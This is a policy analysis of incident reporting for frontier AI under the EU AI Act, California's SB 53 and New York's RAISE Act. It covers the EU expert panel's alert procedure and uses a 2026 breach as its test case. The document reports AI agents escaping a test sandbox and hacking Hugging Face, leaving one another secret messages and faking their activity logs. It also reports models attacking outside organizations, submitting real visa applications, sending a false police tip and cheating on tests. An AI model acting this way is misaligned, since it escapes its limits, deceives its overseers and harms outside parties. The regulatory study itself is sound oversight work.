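|---|---|---|
| List of models with systemic risk | Which models have that status, subject to protection for trade secrets | Nothing about test results or incidents |
| Assessment of the Code of Practice | Whether the Code adequately covers the Act's duties | Nothing about an individual company's reports |
| General review of the Act | How the law is working and whether it needs changes | No account of Model Reports or incident numbers |
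| Annual report of the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders | The forum's own activities | Nothing, because developers do not file with the forum |

The list required by Article 52 could help outsiders work out which companies should be filing Model Reports. It would not show whether a company had submitted one, but a journalist could ask the Commission about any model on the list.

Article 112 of the Act requires the first full general review by 2 August 2029 and another every four years. The Act also requires an evaluation of the AI Office's work and powers by August 2028. The Commission could use incident reports as evidence in these reviews and publish general findings, but it could comply without doing so.

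The Commission already shares some findings with selected groups. According to Uuk, on 16 November 2026 the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. The forum includes representatives of companies and civil society, so the information reached people outside government. However, the presentation was not a regular public account of what developers have reported.

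A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and the Commission could release more information in the same way. Article 78 protects trade secrets and investigations but does not make every fact about a filing confidential, so the Commission could probably publish the yearly number of incident reports without naming the companies.

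## European Union: how the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The AI Office can learn about dangerous models from developers and from a scientific panel of 60 outside experts that advises it. If a majority of the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert". The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel has no general right to read what developers report, and its rules do not give it the power to send alerts to the public. Neither California nor New York has created a comparable body.

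### The members and their independence

Article 68 of the AI Act required the Commission to set up the scientific panel. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025). *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that these rules differed significantly from an earlier draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began two months later.

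The panel has 60 members, all named on the European Commission's website, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Eleven members come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work at universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organizations linked to the public sector. Bengio and another member, Matthias Samwald, also helped write the Code of Practice, so they know well what a Model Report should contain. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

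No panel member may work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The contract rule covers the member's own contracts, so if a developer paid a member's institute to test models, the member would presumably have to declare it but would not automatically have to leave the panel.

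The panel is less independent of the Commission, which selects the members, decides whether to renew their terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. But the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out. The regulation's grounds for dismissal concern independence and secrecy, so the Commission could not easily remove an expert for disagreeing with it.

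Pay may influence what the experts work on. The Commission pays them to lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests. Experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently do so unpaid, alongside their regular jobs.

### Two grounds for an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the official text of the rules on alerts. The panel may issue one if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

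- that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

Under the first ground, the panel must identify a specific danger, but it does not have to prove that the model has caused harm or that its developer has broken the law. A general worry that AI is progressing too fast would not be enough. A problem that affected a single town presumably would not be enough either.

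The panel could use the second ground to expose a developer that had not told the Commission about a powerful model. For example, an expert might estimate from public information about a developer's chips that training a model took 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold. If the developer had never notified the Commission, the panel could send an alert. The Commission could designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the developer would then have to comply with the stricter duties.

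An alert must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. An alert can therefore be based entirely on published research or on the experts' own tests.

The Act exempts research before release, so it is less clear whether the panel can issue an alert about a model that no customer can use yet. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the same doubt about the models that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could argue that an alert about such a model was invalid. If a released model had the same weakness, the panel could avoid this argument by directing the alert at that model instead.

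### From a first suspicion to the AI Office's answer

Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027 a computer scientist on the panel is testing a model that anyone in the EU can use. She finds that a small change in the wording of a request bypasses the model's safeguards. The model then breaks into her replica of a control system that many European water companies use. She suspects that the developer's tests revealed this ability before release, and she wants to see the results.

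She can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission. But she must become a rapporteur, the member who leads a task with the help of up to two contributors, before she can request the developer's documents.

| Date | Step | Time limit in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | The Commission appoints her as rapporteur, along with two contributors | None |
| 19 April | At least 20 of the 60 members authorize her request for the test results, and she sends it to the AI Office | None |
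| 3 May | The AI Office approves the request | Two weeks from receiving a complete request |
| 24 May | The developer has supplied the results, and the three experts can read them | None |
| 7 June | At least 31 members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it through a secure interface | None |
| 21 June | The AI Office decides whether to act | Two weeks from receiving a complete alert |

This process takes 11 weeks, and the regulation sets time limits for only two of the steps. The panel could act much faster without the documents. If 31 members had voted for an alert on 12 April based on her own tests, the AI Office would have had to decide by 26 April.

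The figure of 31 is based on reading "a simple majority of the members" as more than half of the whole panel, including members who do not vote. Collecting 31 votes from part-time experts in about 40 countries could be slow.

The panel's rules of procedure may allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish these rules, but the Commission's web page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention them.

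After receiving the alert, the AI Office must either launch measures or close the alert. It can first ask for more information, and the alert counts as incomplete until the panel provides it. If the office asked for further test data on 18 June and received it on 25 June, its deadline would move to 9 July. The regulation does not limit how often the office can ask for more information.

The available measures range from asking the developer questions to requesting that it restrict or withdraw the model. The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any of them. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

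None of these measures is compulsory, because under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. If the AI Office closes an alert, even one about a dangerous model, the regulation does not require it to give the panel its reasons or to inform the Board. By contrast, the office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and it must regularly report to the Board on such requests. The drafters may simply have overlooked this difference.

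Two weeks is also little time for a small staff to check a technical claim. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The deadline applies only to the decision to act, so the office could meet it by sending the developer a list of questions on 21 June. The water companies might remain exposed for weeks afterwards.

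Still, the expert would be in a weaker position in California. She could report her findings through the Cal OES portal, but officials could leave them unread.

### What the panel can see

The panel does not automatically receive Model Reports, incident reports or any other document that developers send to the AI Office. The regulation sets out only one way for the panel to get them, which is the request in the example, and the AI Office controls most of that process.

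A rapporteur must show that a refusal "will prevent" her from carrying out her task and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The AI Office weighs her request against the developer's interest in protecting its trade secrets. The office could argue that she does not need the test results, because an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk. She could reply that her colleagues will not vote for an alert until they know whether the danger is real. Both arguments fit the text, so the outcome will depend largely on how willing the office is to grant such requests.

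The Commission could also decline to appoint her as rapporteur. She could still draft an alert and ask her colleagues to vote for it, but she could not request documents.

The procedure works poorly for documents that the AI Office already holds. It allows the panel to ask the Commission to request information from a developer and share it with the panel. Read literally, the procedure would require the Commission to ask the developer for a second copy of a Model Report already in the office's files. The office could probably show the report to panel members whose advice it wanted, since they have the same duty to keep it secret, but the regulation gives them no right to insist on this.

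Incident reports pose a more basic problem, because the panel cannot request a report it does not know about. The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell panel members when a developer reports an incident. If a company reported a theft of model weights and the news never leaked, the panel would learn of it only if the office chose to tell its members.

Even if a request succeeds, the AI Office can give access only to the rapporteur and the two contributors, and only for a limited time. It can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. In the example, at least 28 of the 31 votes for the alert would have to come from members who had not seen the developer's test results. The rapporteur might be able to share her conclusions with them, but they would have to take much of the evidence on trust. This makes alerts based on public evidence easier to adopt, although the developer's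 confidential files may contain the best evidence of danger.

The Commission can appoint experts from the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. This could involve testing the model, and may let those experts see more than they would in their usual panel role. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would compromise the expert's other work for the panel.

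Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must not reveal confidential information learned through the panel's work. Members must also follow the Commission's rules on classified information and the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after they leave. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

### Whether the panel can warn the public

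The panel of independent scientists sends its alert about a dangerous model to the AI Office, the only recipient listed in Article 90. The article does not give the panel the power to warn the public, and the regulation's publication rules do not mention alerts.

| Material | Must the secretariat publish it? |
|---|---|
| Members' names, CVs and declarations | Yes |
| The panel's rules of procedure | Yes |
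| Opinions and recommendations | Yes, unless this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests |
| Participants in hearings, and the hearings' conclusions | Yes |
| Qualified alerts | Not mentioned |
| Minutes, votes and dissenting views | Not mentioned |

The secretariat probably does not have to publish the panel's alerts. It must publish opinions that the panel gives while carrying out its tasks under Article 68(3), and alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so an advocate of openness could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion. But the regulation treats alerts separately, with their own chapter and a secure channel for sending them. The regulation does not expressly forbid the Commission from publishing an alert with the confidential parts removed, but the Commission would decide whether to do so.

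A journalist could request a copy of an alert under the EU's general law on access to documents, but would first have to suspect that the alert existed. The Commission would probably refuse the request during an investigation.

Hearings offer the panel a more promising way to raise a concern publicly. If at least three members ask, the chair may request that the secretariat organize a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence, including evidence for an alert. The secretariat must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. In the example, the panel could invite water companies, security researchers and the developer to discuss attacks on control systems. The published conclusions could warn other water companies without disclosing the alert. However, the AI Office helps run the secretariat, and the regulation does not specify whether the secretariat may refuse to hold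 a hearing.

Individual members have more freedom than the panel as a whole. They serve in a personal capacity, and the regulation does not forbid them to comment on public information or publish their own research. The computer scientist could publish the tests she ran before contacting the AI Office, although she would be wise to tell the developer first so that it could fix the weakness. She would be in a harder position after reading the developer's confidential results, because the company could claim that anything she said afterwards drew on them. An expert who expects to speak publicly may therefore prefer not to request access to such results.

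A member also takes a risk by revealing that the panel has sent an alert or that the AI Office has closed one, because the regulation does not specify whether these facts are confidential. A mistake could lead to dismissal, so a cautious member would treat them as secret. A member who lost a vote on an alert would face the same problem in explaining publicly why the majority was wrong.

### The arguments over public alerts

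Publishing alerts would help people protect themselves. In the example, the water companies need to know about the attack most urgently, yet neither Article 90 nor the regulation requires anyone to tell them. Publication would also make it harder for the AI Office to ignore the panel. The office can currently close an alert without explaining why, and outsiders may never learn that the panel disagreed with it.

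Scientists can assess an incident in public, as a separate UN panel has done. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that has no enforcement powers but publishes its findings. On 21 September 2026, the panel released an assessment of the Hugging Face breach. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it warned that stopping the incident did not guarantee that humans could reliably keep AI agents under control. Bengio, a member of the EU's panel, co-chairs the UN panel and has therefore already spoken publicly about the breach, though in a different role.

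However, there are good reasons not to publish every alert immediately. Describing the weakness in the water system before the developer had fixed it could help criminals exploit it. The panel also needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so some alerts will be mistaken, and publishing a mistaken one could seriously damage a small company. If members knew every alert would become public, they might wait for stronger proof before voting, which would defeat much of the purpose of a low threshold. Developers would also have more reason to fight requests for their documents.

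Most of these objections concern the timing of publication, so they support a delay more than permanent secrecy. Once the AI Office had decided what to do and the developer had fixed any weakness, the office could publish a short account, including its reasons if it closed the alert. The risk to a company's reputation would remain, but if the office had found no danger, it could say so. In urgent cases, it could warn the people at risk immediately without releasing the alert.

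### The panel's first six months

The panel does not appear to have published any opinion or recommendation since its appointment. No qualified alert has become public, though the panel could have sent one in confidence.

The panel's most visible work concerns the incidents in which models escaped from tests. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss of control, whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, attended. She said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel has not publicly said whether it agrees.

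After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the main subjects were every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, safety and security as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. It was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, Stanciuc reported.

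The panel thus influenced an inquiry without issuing an alert, as far as is publicly known. The Commission does not need an alert to question a developer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had already used its new powers for the first time in August 2026, to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. An alert is likely to matter more when the AI Office has missed a danger or is reluctant to act on it. The Hugging Face breach was neither hidden nor ignored, so it did not test the panel in that situation.

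The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office updated members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. They then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Five days earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had described the panel's work to the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not indicate whether the panel has requested a Model Report or an incident report.

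## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the channels

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for about six months, the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, and the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers about two weeks later. The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI, not from a regulator. In Cal OES's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The EU's rules probably did, although OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts research.

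### The breach and similar incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

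OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, no human had told the models to do so.

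In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation based on access OpenAI had granted them. Agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem.

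Other companies soon disclosed similar events. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations, and Meta also reported unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed only in late September and told the police in early October.

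Most of these incidents became public because the developer chose to disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell how many others have happened. As KQED pointed out in July, a developer's silence does not prove that its models have stayed within their limits.

### The three categories that require actual harm

Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident and concluded that the three requiring actual harm did not apply.

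The first concerns access to a model's weights, but no public account suggests that anyone stole or changed OpenAI's, and the breach injured nobody.

The second, a catastrophic risk that materializes, comes closer to fitting. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both types of conduct. But the harm was far below the definition's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

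In ordinary language, the third category describes the breach best, because OpenAI lost control of its models. However, the category only covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so Hugging Face's costs of investigating and repairing its systems do not count. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, financial or property damage would have been enough, and OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach.

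### Why the deception category is arguable

The fourth category, deception of the developer, does not require harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might instead have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. The public accounts at the time did not establish which explanation was correct.

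The August investigation makes it much easier to argue that there was deception. An agent that fakes its activity log misleads the people who use the log to monitor it, and in this case those people worked for OpenAI. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents can leave notes for one another without misleading their developer. OpenAI could still object that software has no intent to deceive. But SB 53 refers to deceptive "techniques", which suggests that the method matters more than any intent.

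The condition about evaluations is also open to dispute. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. The test was designed to draw out hacking on a specific task in a controlled setting and, as far as they knew, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. A model that fakes its logs to cheat on a hacking test is doing more than the test was meant to measure.

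### Why "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest element

Even if the models deceived OpenAI, the deception must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. A model that can hack by itself could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential damage. The breach caused limited financial harm and injured nobody, so it was far less severe than an attack that could kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion.

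A lawyer for the state could reply that SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI believed it had confined its models, but hundreds of agents then attacked a real company. The increase looks substantial compared with the risk OpenAI thought it was taking before the test. Agents that can break into a technology company might also be able to break into a payment system or a hospital network.

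This broader reading fits the Legislature's aim, stated in *California SB 53* (2025), of helping the government respond when dangerous capabilities appear. It also fits the instruction that courts interpret the act liberally.

OpenAI could answer that its models were trying to pass a test, not to cause damage, and that one successful break-in doesn't show a material risk of mass casualties. It could add that the faked logs would have to demonstrate the increased risk, not just accompany a worrying attack. A court would probably have agreed with OpenAI on the facts known in July, but the evidence published in August makes the case closer.

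Arnold and Llerena also criticize SB 53 for requiring a report only after the developer has established that an incident shows deception and increased risk. Officials may need a report to find out whether either is true. For example, the breach would be more worrying if OpenAI had secured its test environment well and given the models little incentive to cheat. OpenAI knows these details, but Cal OES would have to ask for them, and SB 53 gives the agency no power to require an answer.

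### What Cal OES concluded

At the state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The word "threshold" suggests that he was thinking about the amount of harm or risk rather than whether the models had been deceptive. He also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about faked logs. Cal OES does not appear to have said publicly whether those findings changed its view.

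A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the Legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident failed the test. The office could help developers by publishing its reasoning on each element of the fourth category, which wouldn't require revealing any company's confidential report.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are secret, the lack of any public sign of them could mean that no incidents have qualified, that companies have failed to report some, or that Cal OES has received reports and kept them confidential.

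A report on the breach might have given Cal OES little beyond what OpenAI published, because SB 53 requires so few details. Arnold and Llerena list many other facts that officials would need, such as how long the attack went undetected, whether there had been earlier warning signs, how quickly OpenAI alerted the victim and when it planned to resume testing. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so some officials may have learned more outside the SB 53 process.

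### What New York's identical definition would have done

The RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words, so applying that definition to the breach would have raised the same doubts about increased risk. But New York's office does not have to adopt Snow's interpretation. If similar models attacked a company in February 2027, the office could decide the incident was reportable even if Cal OES decided it was not.

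The reasonable-belief test could also matter in a case like this, where important evidence emerges gradually. Suppose a developer decides soon after a breach that it does not have to report, and six weeks later an investigator shows it that the models faked their logs. If all the evidence together would now convince a reasonable person that a critical safety incident had occurred, the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The same evidence might start California's 15-day period, but the developer could more easily argue there that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

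The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered the breach more easily, because a critical failure of a developer's controls could be reportable even if no deception was involved. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not show an increased risk of mass harm.

### Whether an internal-use summary should have mentioned the breach

OpenAI's summaries to Cal OES of its catastrophic-risk assessments might have covered the breach even if no incident report was due. The agents operated inside OpenAI's own systems for weeks, and an assessment of the danger they posed there seems to be the kind of information the summaries are for, although a company could argue that testing a model is not "internal use".

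The larger difficulty is that SB 53 requires a summary of assessments, not of events, so OpenAI would have had to mention the breach only if it formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. After the breach, however, OpenAI took steps that would be hard to explain without such an assessment. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, The Next Web reported. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company also said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI suspended some internal work on Astra until it could strengthen security.

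If OpenAI follows the default quarterly schedule, its summary from around the start of October should therefore have covered these conclusions, which would have been hard to explain honestly without mentioning the breach. A summary that called the company's containment reliable and left out the breach might also have violated the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The preceding summary, due around the start of July, might have been more useful. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If it had assessed the danger and told Cal OES, the office would have been warned about two weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. But OpenAI may have had nothing to summarize if it had noticed the activity without assessing it as a catastrophic risk. A faster channel for unexplained behavior could take reports before a company had finished a formal assessment.

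### Whether EU rules required a report

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so the report was due by 26 July. The company told the AI Office about the breach, but it is unclear from public accounts when it did so or whether it considered itself legally obliged to.

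One of the two main arguments that the AI Act itself did not require a report is that the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the AI Office might have to show that the break-in seriously harmed Hugging Face's property.

The other argument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. OpenAI was running an internal test, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception probably doesn't help the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

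The Commission has two better replies. First, OpenAI described only one of the two models as unreleased, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for work before release would not obviously cover later tests of it. Second, the Act's duty to assess systemic risks also covers a model's development, so the Commission could find that OpenAI had managed its risks badly even if the company had no duty to file an incident report.

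A broad research exemption would have odd results. A company would have to report a break-in by a model it sold to customers, but not the same break-in by a stronger model with its safeguards switched off. Hugging Face would suffer the same harm in both cases. On the other hand, the drafters wanted to let companies find and fix problems before release without facing all the duties that apply to products. A company may also study dangerous behavior less openly if every experiment could bring a penalty.

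### The Commission's inquiries

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced in October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

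By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not announced the formal investigations it was preparing, according to Stanciuc.

These inquiries show an advantage of the EU's approach over California's. When the companies' voluntary accounts left gaps, the AI Office could demand more information without first proving that the breach met the definition of a serious incident. But the AI Office sent its requests almost three months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the public still does not know what the companies answered.

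### How California's reporting might change

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. It could show whether OpenAI should have reported the breach under the existing definition, though it will not change the law. It could also examine what OpenAI knew about its agents in May and June, which METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate. Bonta's view on the deception category would matter because only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report.

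Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI published a proposal to strengthen SB 53. It would require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal focuses on conduct that threatens another organization's security and confidential information, so the breach of Hugging Face would clearly qualify. The visa applications probably would not, because no public account suggests that the model broke through security or obtained confidential information. A model that deceived its own developer without attacking anyone else would not qualify either.

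In September, the Governor of California signed Executive Order N-9-26, seeking advice on a wider definition that would cover at least the attacks on Hugging Face and other organizations. He also sought advice on whether independent organizations should verify the risk assessments that companies file. If verification covered the internal-use summaries, Cal OES would no longer have to rely entirely on what a developer chose to test and disclose.

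In November, Newsom's administration responded by recommending expanded incident reporting. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the recommendations came from a panel of experts Newsom had convened, and that he presented them in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation. His announcement does not give a new definition or deadline, but it calls for transparency about the automation of AI research, which companies may currently be able to leave out of their summaries if they do not consider it a catastrophic risk.

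California could borrow a definition from voluntary guidance that federal agencies published in October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An incident caused mainly by an outsider's manipulation does not count. The table shows how the definitions would probably apply to different events.

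| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models escape a test and break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| A model fakes its logs but attacks nobody outside the company | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if significant |
| A model submits visa applications on a real government website | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
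| Human thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is injured | No | No | No |

The Legislature removed the general duty to report stolen weights in 2025, and a better definition of lost control would not restore it (last row). Arnold and Llerena would make both theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm.

On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week. The order would let agencies begin preparing for AI safety laws he expects the Legislature to pass, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Cal OES could design new forms or recruit staff, for instance. But an executive order cannot change the definition in SB 53, so developers' legal duties would stay the same until the Legislature acted.

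Newsom would prefer a special session so that new laws could take effect quickly, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" but has not yet said what that would include. A bill passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure.

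### Whether a lower threshold would overwhelm officials

The main argument against these changes is that a low threshold would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, so minor cases would take time away from dangerous ones. The Cal OES spokesperson's warning against making every cybersecurity incident reportable reflects a similar concern.

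A careless definition could cause this problem. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app made a screenshot of a fake version instead. This was deceptive, but officials would learn little from thousands of similar reports. A law that covered every attempt to get around an instruction might also lead companies to submit automated reports that nobody had properly examined.

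But the incidents at issue have been much rarer. Newsom's office has referred to dozens of them. Cal OES could read that many short reports a year, especially if a developer had to file only one for an attack involving hundreds of agents. California could exclude most ordinary cheating by requiring reports only when a model acted on an outside system without permission or seriously undermined its developer's monitoring.

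Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover more events because it requires so little information about each one. They would use narrow definitions only for more demanding reports. For less urgent events, a company could send a brief notice and provide details later, or combine several events in a periodic report. Officials could then concentrate on emergencies and still learn about weaker warning signs.

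Voluntary reporting could cover events that fall below the mandatory threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and examines how other safety-critical industries use both mandatory and voluntary channels. Near misses are useful mainly in large numbers. If one model briefly evades monitoring, it may have exploited an unusual mistake, but ten similar cases at different companies would suggest a common weakness. Cal OES can see that pattern only if companies report the cases.

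More reporting also has drawbacks for companies. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Companies may respond by having lawyers remove the most useful details. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements OpenAI proposed could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by making development more expensive. This objection applies more to continuous monitoring during training than to sending Cal OES a short notice after an incident.

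Whatever threshold the Legislature sets may need to change as models improve. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators limited power to make such changes, so that they could add new kinds of incident and stop collecting reports on those they already understand well. Cal OES has no such power under SB 53, so it would have to ask the Legislature to correct a new definition that produced too many trivial reports.

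## Penalties, investigative powers and how a missing report would be found

A large developer that hides a critical safety incident risks a fine of up to $1 million in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, it is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, which for the biggest developers would be hundreds of millions of euros. These fines deter a company only if somebody might discover the omission. Neither state act expressly empowers the office that receives the reports to demand a company's records, so a missing report would probably come to light through an employee, a victim or the attorney general.

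### Who can seek a fine, and for what

Under SB 53, the California Legislature allows a civil penalty against a large frontier developer that does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

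The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so victims of an incident cannot, and Cal OES cannot impose fines. The words "as required" presumably cover late reports, although a court would probably treat a report filed on the sixteenth day as a minor violation.

The $1 million limit applies to each violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a company promised in its framework to report a certain kind of incident, then hid one and left it out of a reassuring internal-use summary. The state could argue that this was three violations and ask for $3 million.

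Until September 2025, the bill's maximum penalty was $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. New York also cut its penalties. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current amounts.

New York's current act penalizes the same four kinds of conduct as California's, and the attorney general again enforces the penalties by suing. The New York State Senate text doesn't define a "subsequent" violation. If the attorney general sued over two hidden incidents at once, the company might argue that the higher penalty limit did not apply to either, because no court had yet found it liable for the first.

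New York's office can impose penalties itself, but only over registration and fees. After notice and a hearing, it can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The attorney general could perhaps seek up to $1 million more, since the statement is also a document the act requires. The office has to rely on the attorney general to seek penalties for a missing incident report or internal-use summary.

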